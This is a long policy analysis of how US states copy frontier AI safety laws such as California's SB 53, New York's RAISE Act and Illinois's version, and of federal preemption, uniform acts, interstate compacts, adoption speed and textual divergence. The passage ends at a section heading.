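He is more concerned about laws that states have not written yet. The bar would cover 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expects models to become more dangerous and legislatures more willing to act. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that the country could be left with the 2026 rules for much longer than three years.

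Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only state rules on the same subject. That seems a good deal for people who want consistency. Most of SB 53's text would become federal law, along with a stronger version of the Illinois audit. States would lose the chance to go further, which is what the safety advocates who support copying value most.

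Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Jung reported that a commission of House Democrats said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive talks, and noted that Anthropic wants any preemption read narrowly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would similarly limit preemption to areas with a clear link to national security, such as cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It would let states keep all their powers until a strong federal system is running.

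Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that on July 23 the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers.

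Congress had passed neither by early December. On November 22, after the midterm elections, Obernolte said that "we actually could get this done this year". Charles (2026), in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, reported that major parts of Obernolte's package had cleared their committees and were waiting for a House vote. The Senate would still have to agree within weeks. Any bill that hasn't passed expires when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors have to start again.

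### The case for letting states differ

Supporters of state variation often cite Justice Louis Brandeis's description of a state as a laboratory that can try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, issued with groups representing state legislatures, state governments, cities and mayors, points to the AI working groups and public hearings that state and local leaders had already organized and the bipartisan AI laws they had passed.

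CSIS supplies the best evidence for this view. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The shutdown rule was one of the most controversial parts of the bill, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains it. Lighter bills, based on what leading companies were already doing, became law. Legislators dropped outside review from both the California and New York bills before Illinois enacted it.

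If Congress had copied SB 53 in September 2025 and barred states from adding anything, Illinois would have had no audit requirement, and OpenAI might never have endorsed one. The Great American AI Act now includes audits too. The states' drafts gave Congress better material than it would have had a year earlier.

But this evidence shows much more about which rules legislatures will pass than about which rules make AI safer. Only California's law is in force so far. Bullock reports that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, while its competitors publish much more. California's wording apparently allows this. Starting in January 2027, New York will test a possible fix by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail" and giving the new office some power to make rules.

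Even then, the results will be hard to interpret, because a frontier developer publishes one framework for the whole country. When one state raises its speed limit, researchers can compare its roads with those of its neighbors, but no states will be left unaffected by New York's law for comparison. If xAI's framework gets longer in 2027, the cause might be New York's wording, the approaching Illinois audits or pressure from customers. A bad rule would also reach the whole country through these frameworks, which undermines Brandeis's claim that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country.

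States can still learn from each other in sequence. If someone finds a gap in California's rule, the next legislature can close it. This requires some state to be free to go first, which is a good reason not to settle on a uniform text early. But states don't have to stay different forever to learn this way, so it is a poor argument against aligning their laws once people know what works.

The usual reply is that companies pay for this learning. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. Frazier and Thierer say that changing a privacy policy can cost an average start-up more than $6,000 in legal fees. These figures are relevant to AI laws that cover companies of every size, but less relevant to the frontier AI laws, which mostly exempt small companies.

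For large developers, the number of states with different laws matters more than the cost of any one law. If each state's law cost $1 million a year in lawyers, filings and fees, a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.6% of its revenue complying with three laws and 10% complying with fifty. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a company could tolerate the present differences and still fear that many more states will pass their own laws. Separate laws would also distract the engineers trying to contain a serious incident, because those who understand what the model did would have to answer questions from several agencies at the same time.

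### Where the governors stand

Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a Democrat, began forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI in the fall of 2026, arguing that states had to fill a gap left by federal inaction, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. He leads the group with Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah, and it published its principles on November 22. According to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), the governors want states to work toward a common approach, with "consistency across state frameworks", and want the new Congress to draw on their advice when it writes a federal law.

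Under the governors' plan, described in Stanciuc (2026), *‘Humans must stay in control’*, the federal government would handle national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, while states would govern how people and organizations use it. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other, or favor large companies over small ones. The plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for developers to report serious breaches and safety incidents. Charles reports that the governors will judge any attempt at preemption against their association's existing principles on federalism.

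This division is close to those in Perault and Ramaswamy's proposal a year earlier and in the Great American AI Act. It is awkward for California, New York and Illinois, because frontier AI transparency laws mostly address national risks from development. If Congress passed a strong frontier transparency law, the governors' own principles would suggest letting it replace state ones. Consistency across states would then matter most for laws on the use of AI, such as those on chatbots, hiring and health care.

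The principles also give states a reason to align their frontier AI laws until Congress acts. Because they come from two Republican and two Democratic governors, they could help the copying strategy spread beyond states with Democratic governors. But agreeing on principles is much easier than passing a bill, and the support won't be bipartisan in practice until Indiana or Utah enacts a frontier AI law.

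The line between development and use is also blurry. A company might make a chatbot safer for children by filtering its answers after release or by retraining the model. If a state required safer chatbots without specifying the method, its law could count as regulating either use or development, depending on which method worked.

### Do the state laws violate the Constitution?

Some opponents of state AI laws say that states have no right to pass them, even while Congress does nothing. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much on their own, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy divide it into three rules. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, control transactions that happen entirely outside its borders, or impose a burden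 on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The third rule is called *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 case.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, and most affected farms were in other states. Producers predicted that their costs would rise by 9.2%, or roughly $300 million. The Supreme Court rejected their suit by five votes to four. It held that practical effects on business in other states do not make a state law almost automatically invalid. The five justices in the majority gave different reasons for rejecting the *Pike* claim. Four noted that farmers could change all their farms, keep separate pigs for California or stop selling there. The four dissenters thought the producers had described a large enough burden for the case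 to continue.

Perault and Ramaswamy, whose firm invests in AI companies, argue that AI developers lack the choices the farmers had. In their view, a developer cannot write a safety framework that covers only California, a company that releases a model's weights publicly cannot keep the model out of New York, and a company that gives its chatbot away has no price to raise.

The first point is true, but it doesn't show that the burden is large. A few documents and incident reports should cost a large developer a tiny fraction of its revenue, compared with 9.2% for the pork producers. The other points were strongest against the original RAISE Act, which the critics were addressing in September 2025. That bill could have stopped a company in Washington State from releasing an open model. The enacted law has no such ban and mostly spares the start-ups the critics were worried about.

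The laws also do not seem to discriminate against out-of-state companies. SB 53 applies equally to companies from every state, and its heaviest duties fall on Californian ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The claim that a state law controls business in other states is harder to dismiss. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales made outside Minnesota, even though *Ross* had narrowed the rule against such control. A challenger could say that New York is regulating how a company in Seattle trains and tests its models. New York would answer that its law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That seems the better argument after *Ross*, but another court might disagree.

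State laws that match should be somewhat easier to defend in court than laws that differ. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, largely because Arkansas required straight ones and nearly every other state allowed them. A truck crossing both states would have had to stop and change its mudguards. An AI developer can satisfy California, New York and Illinois with one framework, and each matching law adds little to the burden of the first. A fourth state's law would be at much greater risk of being struck down if it prohibited something that California required.

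Matching laws gives states no protection against other kinds of claim, and it may help a successful challenge in one state succeed in others. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the federal appeals court covering California has found that similar disclosure laws for social media companies burdened free speech. If a court held that SB 53's framework duty violated the First Amendment, a company could use the same argument against the nearly identical duties in New York and Illinois. States with different wording would have a better chance of distinguishing their laws from SB 53.

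### What a federal law would do to each route

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, regardless of how the state came to pass it. If Congress enacted the Great American AI Act as drafted, the main duties in all three copied statutes would become unenforceable. Some incident reporting requirements might survive, because the draft leaves states free to regulate what happens after deployment. A state could argue that it may still require a report when a model already on the market causes a disaster. It would have a weaker case for requiring reports about a model still in training.

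Preempted state laws would stay on the books, and states could normally enforce them again when the three years ended. By then their definitions would be several years old, and each legislature would have to decide separately whether to update them.

A **uniform act** would be no safer, because it becomes an ordinary state statute once a state passes it. The ULC could at least use the three years to revise its text and offer every state the same update. Congress can also favor a uniform act. Its 2000 law on electronic signatures let states replace the main federal rules by enacting the ULC's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in its official form. Congress could do the same for frontier AI, for example by letting state attorneys general enforce any state law that matched an official text. States would then have a strong reason not to change the wording.

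An **interstate compact without congressional consent** is also state law for preemption purposes. A contract among states cannot override an act of Congress, so members would still be bound by their promises to each other but could not enforce the preempted rules against developers. The joint commission would be the most affected, because it would still have to pay staff, while developers would probably stop paying fees for a portal they no longer had to use. A statute, by contrast, can go unused for three years at no cost.

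An **interstate compact with Congress's consent** would be more likely to survive preemption, since consent can give it the force of federal law. A later preemption statute would then conflict with another federal law. Courts try to give effect to both laws and are reluctant to conclude that Congress repealed the earlier one without saying so. A ban on "state" laws about AI development might therefore leave the compact's rules standing. Congress could still expressly override them, and when it approves a compact, it often reserves the right to change or withdraw its consent.

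## How long each route takes to reach many states

California enacted SB 53, and Illinois enacted its own version 280 days later. A uniform act that the ULC began drafting on the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53 would not have reached its first floor debate by then. But this comparison overstates the speed advantage of copying, because it compares the first states willing to copy a law with a process meant for all fifty. A fairer comparison separates the time spent writing a text from the time states take to pass it.

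### Drafting time

The ULC's two-year minimum exists mostly because the full commission debates drafts only once a year. Most acts need only four two-day committee meetings, according to Virginia's *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2026). Harder subjects take longer. Revising one article of the Uniform Commercial Code takes four years on average, and the Uniform Probate Code took ten. The ULC can approve an act after a single annual meeting, but only in "extraordinary circumstances", according to Hawaii's *2025 Report of the Commission to Promote Uniform Legislation* (2025).

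California was not much faster. Its legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the governor signed SB 53 about 20 months later, after he had vetoed the first bill and experts had written a report. Copying California's text saved time only for later states. Governor Hochul signed New York's original bill 81 days after SB 53 became law. She signed the amendment containing California's text 98 days later, and Illinois followed 101 days after that.

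A compact has no fixed drafting period. The Nurse Licensure Compact lets a nurse licensed in one member state work in the others. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing endorsed the idea for it and approved its text in the same year, 1997.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) gives electronic signatures and records the same legal status as ink and paper. The ULC approved it in July 1999. California enacted a version within months, and most states had followed within about three years.

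The last few states took two decades to adopt the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). By early 2020, 47 states had adopted it and Washington was about to, according to the Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6028* (2020). DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) reported that Illinois became the 49th state on June 25, 2021, leaving only New York.

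All three latecomers already had their own laws on electronic signatures. Washington's law licensed companies that verified digital signatures, and the state did not repeal it until 2019, long after federal law had made it obsolete. Illinois kept its Electronic Commerce Security Act until it adopted UETA. A legislature with a working statute gains little from replacing it, and lawyers and agencies have to learn the new one.

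A uniform frontier AI act could run into the same problem. California, New York and Illinois would probably be the slowest to adopt it, since each would have to give up wording it had bargained for. But without them, the act would not apply in the states where the leading developers and many of their customers are.

### How far an ordinary uniform act gets

UETA is one of the ULC's great successes, so it is a poor guide to how a new act will fare. The Nebraska Commission on Uniform State Laws' *2025 Annual Report to the Nebraska State Legislature* (2025) lists the number of uniform and model acts each state has enacted. North Dakota has the most, with 183. Illinois has 126 and California 119. New York has 86, fewer than any other state except Georgia.

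Those figures add up to about 6,060 enactments in the fifty states. The ULC has written more than 300 acts, so the average act has reached at most about 20 states. The true average is probably lower, because the state totals count some amendments and revisions separately. Some acts are too new to have spread, and the ULC has replaced or withdrawn others, but an act that reaches nearly every state is still unusual.

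Nebraska's report also lists the acts the state has passed, usually with the year the ULC approved each one. For the 125 entries with both dates, the median gap between approval and passage is four years. About a third passed within two years, and about a quarter took more than ten. These figures leave out every act that Nebraska never passed, so they understate how long a new act is likely to take. Even at the four-year median, an act that the ULC approved in 2029 would reach a state like Nebraska in about 2033.

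The Uniform Law Commission's *Annual Report 2017/2018* (2018) counted 163 introductions and 62 enactments in 2018, or slightly more than one enactment for each participating state and territory. Some states enact fewer. Virginia's commissioners reported on two uniform acts in the state's 2025 session. One failed and the governor vetoed the other. The ULC spends roughly $1.5 million a year helping legislatures with bills and explaining its acts to the public. That money has to cover every act in every state.

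Two acts from 2015 show how much the speed of adoption depends on the subject. One, which lets executors and other representatives manage a dead or incapacitated person's online accounts, had 42 enactments within three years. The other, which updated the rules for agents who sign student athletes, had 12, even though 42 states had enacted the earlier version. The digital accounts act met a new need in every state, and the ULC had rewritten it after internet companies objected to a 2014 version. For most states, adopting the athlete agents act meant replacing a law they already had.

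In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) used cost-benefit analysis to judge which of the ULC's proposals covered areas where every state should have the same law, then compared the results with what legislatures had done. States tended to adopt the acts for which the analysis favored uniformity. But the ULC also proposed many acts that failed this test, and its influence got some of them passed.

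A later article, *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999), drew on the same data and described a second predictor, whether an act belonged to the Uniform Commercial Code. Legislatures passed revisions to the code almost automatically, whereas acts that the ULC wrote without the American Law Institute did not, on average, spread widely. But in 2011 the ULC withdrew a revision of the code's rules on sales and leases that no state had enacted in eight years, according to *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021).

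The 1996 finding may overstate how deliberate legislatures are, because some useful acts pass only once they have a sponsor with enough influence. Massachusetts passed the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in 2018 after 20 years of bills, and uniformity was probably worthwhile there before then.

A frontier AI act looks unpromising on both predictors, because it would not be part of the commercial code and uniformity would mainly help with its forms and definitions.

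### The licensing compacts

Utah was the first state to enact the Nurse Licensure Compact, in March 1998, and the compact began operating about two years later. By 2015 it had only 25 members. That year, the nursing boards approved a new version that required every member to apply the same licensing standards, including criminal background checks. This addressed some states' concern that they would have to admit nurses they would not have licensed themselves. Twenty-six states had enacted the new version by July 2017, largely because existing members had to do so to stay in the system, and 43 states and territories had enacted it by 2025.

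PSYPACT, an interstate compact, lets psychologists treat patients in other member states, mostly by video. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards approved the text in February 2015. Arizona enacted it in 2016, and Georgia became the seventh state in April 2019, which was enough to bring the compact into force. Its commission began accepting applications from psychologists in July 2020.

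By then the pandemic had moved much of psychotherapy online, and patients had scattered to other states. About a dozen states had joined PSYPACT before the pandemic, and about 40 had joined by 2024. The low threshold also helped, because PSYPACT was already in force when demand rose. If it had needed 26 members, as the insurance compact did unless its members had a large enough share of the market, psychologists would have had to wait until about 2021 to use it.

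Both compacts had a lobby in every state. Hospitals wanted to hire nurses from other states, and psychologists wanted to keep patients who moved. A frontier AI compact would have no such lobby. A disaster could create sudden demand for one, as the pandemic did for PSYPACT, but legislatures are more likely to adopt an existing text than to negotiate a new contract.

### How fast copied laws spread

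State privacy law is the best available test of copying on a larger scale, and it was Lehane's model for reverse federalism. In March 2021, Virginia passed a comprehensive privacy law that lets people see, correct and delete data that companies hold about them. It was based largely on a bill that had failed in Washington State. Colorado followed in July 2021 with a similar law, and two more states did so in 2022, seven in 2023 and seven in 2024. That made 18 states in a little over three years, not counting California, whose law is older and different. The spread then paused, and no state passed a new comprehensive law in 2025.

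Eight of the 18 states had Republican governors when their laws passed, so copying can cross party lines. But privacy laws affect retailers, banks and advertisers in every state, and many of those companies preferred Virginia's text to California's stricter one. By contrast, few states have a local industry that wants SB 53.

The table measures how long each text took to reach its third state, because the frontier AI laws have not spread beyond three states. For a uniform act, compact or model law, the clock starts when the drafting body approved the text. For a copied statute, it starts when the first state enacted it.

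| Text | Route | Clock starts | Third state | Later reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | Uniform act | July 1999 | Early 2000 | 47 states by early 2020; 49 by June 2021 |
| Digital accounts act | Uniform act | July 2015 | Early 2016 | 42 enactments by 2018 |
| Nurse Licensure Compact, first version | Compact | December 1997 | 1999 | 25 states by 2015 |
| PSYPACT | Compact | February 2015 | 2017 | About 40 states and territories by 2024 |
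| Insurance Data Security Model Law | Model bill | October 2017 | December 2018 | About 20 states by October 2022 |
| Virginia-style privacy law | Copying | March 2021 | March 2022 | 18 states by mid-2024 |
| SB 53 | Copying | September 2025 | July 2026 | 3 states by early December 2026 |

SB 53 reached a third state in nine months, which is quick but not exceptional. UETA and the digital accounts act spread about as fast once the ULC had approved them. The main advantage of copying is that the first state's law is already in force while other states decide.

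Kobayashi and Ribstein suggest that copying can also be quicker because the ULC has to wait for a consensus, and other groups may hold back while it deliberates. They found that an American Bar Association model law on limited liability companies had produced more uniformity over the period they studied than the ULC's act on the subject. If the ULC started a frontier AI project, a cautious legislature might likewise use it as a reason to postpone its own bill.

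### Does a federal threat speed states up?

In October 2017, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted the Insurance Data Security Model Law. It requires insurers to protect customers' data, investigate cyberattacks and report serious ones to the state within 72 hours. A few days later, the US Treasury Department urged states to pass it promptly and said Congress should legislate if the states did not have uniform rules within five years.

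South Carolina was the first state to pass the model law, in May 2018. Three states passed it that year, five in 2019, three in 2020, seven in 2021 and about three in 2022. When the five years ended, fewer than half the states had passed it, and neither California nor New York had. Congress did not step in. State legislators had little reason to fear the deadline, since the Treasury could only recommend a law.

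States have moved faster when the federal government had more leverage. The Multistate Tax Compact took effect in about seven months while Congress was considering its own tax rules. In 1996, Congress required states to pass the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act by 1998 to receive federal child support money, and every state now has some version of it.

It is less clear how much federal law sped the adoption of UETA. ESIGN, the federal electronic signatures law of 2000, let states replace most of its rules by adopting UETA. The National Notary Association credits this with getting almost every state to act, because states wanted their own law to govern electronic transactions. It probably helped, but California and several other states had adopted UETA before ESIGN passed, and Illinois left its older law exposed to federal preemption until it adopted UETA in 2021 (Locke Lord, *Illinois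 Passes Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, 2021).

In 2017, the Treasury warned states that did nothing, but under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, states that pass AI laws risk lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. A governor who is unsure about a frontier AI bill can avoid these risks by not signing it. The order did not stop New York or Illinois, whose leaders already wanted to act, but it would be more likely to deter a poorer state that depends on the broadband money. The prospect of the Great American AI Act also gives legislators a reason to wait.

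### Three willing states are not fifty

Early adopters are usually the states that most want a law, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly other states will act. For example, the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act requires states that enact it to authenticate and preserve the laws they publish online. The ULC approved it in July 2011. Colorado and California enacted it in 2012, but Arizona did not until May 2016, according to the American Association of Law Libraries' table *UELMA Enactments*.

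The early adopters of frontier AI laws are an even narrower group. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors, large legislative staffs and long sessions. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they have not had one since SB 53 became law. Their first chance to copy it comes in 2027, so that year will be a better test of whether other states do so than 2026 was.

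Widespread interest in AI bills doesn't mean that a particular bill will spread to many states. Legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 (Goodwin, *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI*, 2026), and nearly every state in session introduced at least one that would regulate AI (Jones, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026). But only Illinois joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI transparency law. Most legislators have been more interested in chatbots, children's safety and automated decisions, which their constituents encounter in daily life.

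If SB 53 spread as fast as the Virginia-style privacy laws, about 18 states would have it by the end of 2028. That is probably near the top of the plausible range, because a frontier AI law has little local business support. Ten states might be a more reasonable guess if Congress does nothing. A serious AI incident could make either figure much too low.

### How many states does a frontier AI rule need?

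Some laws are weaker everywhere if even one state doesn't adopt them. In 1950 the ULC approved an act to help collect child support from parents who had moved to another state, but a parent could avoid paying by moving to a state without the act. By 1957 every state had passed it or something close to it, according to Gary and Rosenberg.

The licensing compacts also become more useful as more states join. A nurse can use the compact to move between two states only if both are members. Three states form 3 pairs, 25 form 300, and all 50 form 1,225, so a compact with half the states covers about a quarter of the possible moves.

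A frontier AI transparency law works differently, because one large state's law can reach every leading developer and anyone can read what those developers publish. Kobayashi and Ribstein argued that the number of transactions under the same law matters more than the number of states that adopt it. They had in mind companies that choose one state's law in their contracts. AI developers cannot choose their regulator this way, but the argument still applies.

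How many more states are needed depends on what their supporters want:

- **Published safety information** needs one large state, and California already requires it.
- **Backup enforcement** needs a few. If California's attorney general declined to sue, or a state court interpreted SB 53 narrowly, New York and Illinois could still enforce their own laws. A fourth or fifth state would add a little more protection.
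- **Local access to confidential reports** needs every state that wants them, unless the states that receive them agree to share.
- **Pressure on Congress** probably depends more on which states act than on how many. A law in Utah or Texas would do more to persuade Republican members than one in another Democratic state.
- **Preventing conflicting duties** needs restraint from all fifty, however many of them pass matching laws.

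A frontier AI act would not need forty states to be useful, so the ULC's slow spread is less of a handicap than its late start. Developers will have built their compliance systems around the three existing laws long before a uniform act is ready.

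## Whether adopted texts stay the same

States that start from the same text can still end up with different rules. A legislature may change the text before enacting it, a later legislature may amend it, and courts or agencies may read the same words differently. Two older sets of laws show how far rules can diverge in each of these ways: data breach laws, which states copied from California, and trade secret laws, which they took from the Uniform Law Commission (ULC).

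### Data breach notification

In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when an unauthorized person acquires their personal data. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a data broker, disclosed that it had sold records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. After attorneys general from other states protested, it notified roughly 110,000 people outside California. Many legislatures passed their own laws that year, and the last two states, Alabama and South Dakota, did so in March 2018.

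The laws share California's basic rule, but nobody looked after the text, and the details went in different directions. California's original law set no number of days. Companies had to give notice "without unreasonable delay". Other states copied that phrase or chose a number, and many changed their minds later:

| State | First law | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| California | No fixed number of days (2002) | 30 days from 2026 |
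| Florida | 45 days (2005) | 30 days from 2014 |
| Washington | No fixed number (2005) | 45 days from 2015, 30 days from 2020 |
| Connecticut | No fixed number (2005) | 90 days from 2015, 60 days from 2021 |
| New York | No fixed number (2005) | 30 days from December 2024 |
| Alabama | 45 days (2018) | None |
| South Dakota | 60 days (2018) | None |

Some of these amendments made the states' laws more alike, since four of the seven now use 30 days. But that took two decades, and the state that wrote the template was the last of the four to adopt 30 days.

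States also differ on what triggers a notice. California requires one whenever an unauthorized person acquires the data. Florida lets a company skip the notice if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that the breach probably won't lead to identity theft or other financial harm. Most states have a similar exception. New York's law originally applied only when someone acquired the data, but since 2019 it has also applied when someone only views it.

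Definitions of personal data have diverged the most. California began with a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number and its access code. It has since added medical information, online passwords and genetic data, among other things. North Dakota includes a name combined with a date of birth. If a thief takes a file containing only names and birth dates, a company has to notify its customers in North Dakota but not those in California.

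A company can handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule, but two states contradict each other. California requires the letter to explain what happened, while Massachusetts forbids it to describe the nature of the breach. Companies deal with this by sending Massachusetts residents a different letter, an option that an AI developer publishing one safety framework on its website would not have.

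### The Uniform Trade Secrets Act

The ULC approved the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in 1979, and nearly every state has enacted it. The act protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Most states kept that definition, so the act varies less from state to state than the breach laws do, though the changes that states did make can still decide a case.

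California left out the words about information being "readily ascertainable". Suppose a salesperson leaves with a customer list that anyone could rebuild from public directories in an afternoon. Under the uniform text, the list is not a trade secret. In California it may be one, and the salesperson has to raise its easy availability as a defense. Nebraska narrowed protection by dropping only the word "readily", so information may lose protection if a competitor could lawfully discover it, even with a great deal of work.

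The time limit for suing also varies by state. The uniform act gives an owner three years from when they discovered the theft, or should have discovered it. California kept that limit, while Illinois chose five years and Alabama chose two.

Courts have also split over words that legislatures did not change. The act lets a judge forbid "actual or threatened misappropriation". In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at a competitor for several months, reasoning that he would inevitably use what he knew. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court rejected that theory, reading the act in light of the state's strong protection of employees' freedom to change jobs.

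State courts also disagree about the section of the act that displaces other state-law claims over stolen trade secrets. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2006 that a company could still sue over confidential information that did not qualify as a trade secret, but Hawaii's Supreme Court held in 2010 that the act displaced such claims. The act contains the ULC's standard instruction to interpret it uniformly, but that instruction did not prevent either disagreement.

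These splits matter for frontier AI because California and Illinois, the two states that disagreed about threatened misappropriation, now share a definition of "catastrophic risk", and each state's courts will read it alongside the rest of that state's law.

### Measuring copied text by computer

Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues built a program to find text copied between bills and described it in *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016). It covered more than half a million state bills and about 2,400 model bills from interest groups. A search engine first picked out likely matches for each bill. The program then lined up the words of each pair using a method that biologists developed for comparing genes. It found 45,405 cases of one bill reusing another's text and 14,137 cases of a bill reusing text from a model bill.

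Roughly speaking, the scoring adds two points for each word that matches in order and subtracts one for each word that is different or extra. California's clause on frontier AI frameworks contains the words "describes how the large frontier developer approaches all of the following". An exact copy of those eleven words would score 22. New York's version adds "in detail" and replaces "approaches" with "handles", so it has ten matches, one substitution and two extra words. It scores 17, or 77% of the maximum.

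In *Text as Policy* (2020), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues tested whether such scores measure anything useful, again with about 500,000 state bills. Pairs of bills scored higher when their sponsors had similar politics and when the National Conference of State Legislatures had classed them as the same policy. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills with model legislation. It found that more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years were almost entirely copied from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of those became law.

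*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) found that legislatures with fewer resources copy more of other states' wording. If that holds for AI, states that have yet to act may copy SB 53 more closely than New York and Illinois did, since both have large professional legislatures.

A high similarity score is good evidence that one drafter worked from another's text, but weak evidence that the two laws require the same thing. Replacing "15 days" with "72 hours" barely changes the score of a long bill, but it cuts the deadline by four-fifths. These studies also mostly compare bills as introduced or passed, so they provide little evidence about later amendments and none about how courts apply the wording.

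### How New York and Illinois changed California's text

The frontier AI laws started from very similar texts. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), an earlier bill that did not pass, even copied California's plan for a public computing cluster, changing its name from CalCompute to ILCompute. Most of the differences in the laws that did pass come from bargaining before enactment. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York's legislators won the 72-hour deadline in such talks.

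| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, or from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
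| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes, with weaker remedies |
| Disclosure statement naming owners and contacts | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Administrative costs | No charge to developers | Large developers share them | Large developers share them |
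| What a designated federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal rule requires audits |

The chapter amendment brought New York's penalties much closer to California's. The legislature's original bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

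A legislature can copy most of a whistleblower section and still change how much it protects employees. California and Illinois both forbid frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger or a violation. Both also require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Under the text the California Legislature passed, an employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. A court can award attorney's fees and order temporary relief while the case continues.

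The Illinois General Assembly left California's whistleblower protections out of its AI act. A safety researcher fired in Chicago for raising a warning may still be able to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, but one fired in San Francisco for the same warning has a stronger claim under California's frontier AI law. California's whistleblower section also defines an incident more broadly, to include theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. Illinois uses its narrower definition throughout its act.

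Even lawyers who specialize in the subject can get these comparisons wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine described the anonymous channel, with its monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, as an Illinois addition that went beyond California's SB 53, but SB 53 contains nearly the same paragraph. A company should therefore not rely on a summary to learn which duties differ.

New York has no whistleblower section, while Connecticut enacted something close to that section but nothing else from the adopted text. Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, report that Connecticut's broad AI law, SB 5, has coverage thresholds similar to Illinois's and requires developers to let employees disclose risks anonymously. SB 5 is at most a partial copy, which is presumably why lists of frontier AI transparency laws leave it out.

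**The disclosure statement** is the closest these laws come to a license. New York and Illinois both prohibit a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Either state's agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, without going to court. The renewal dates differ, but a company that updates its statement every year can send the same information to both states.

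Some of the smaller edits could matter more than they appear to:

- California and New York count a company as a frontier developer if it has used, *or intends to use*, enough computing power to cross the threshold. Illinois dropped the words about intention, so a company halfway through a large training run could argue that the Illinois law doesn't cover it yet.
- New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The other two don't, although few universities could afford to train such a model.
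- SB 53 lacks New York's limit to models with some connection to the state, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks this might make it easier to challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.
- New York's office may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities". California and Illinois list their own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, which most naturally means agencies of the same state.

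That last difference could hinder informal cooperation. If New York had a report, it could send it to California's Office of Emergency Services right away, but California's lawyers might doubt that their state could share its own reports with New York.

### One incident under the three laws

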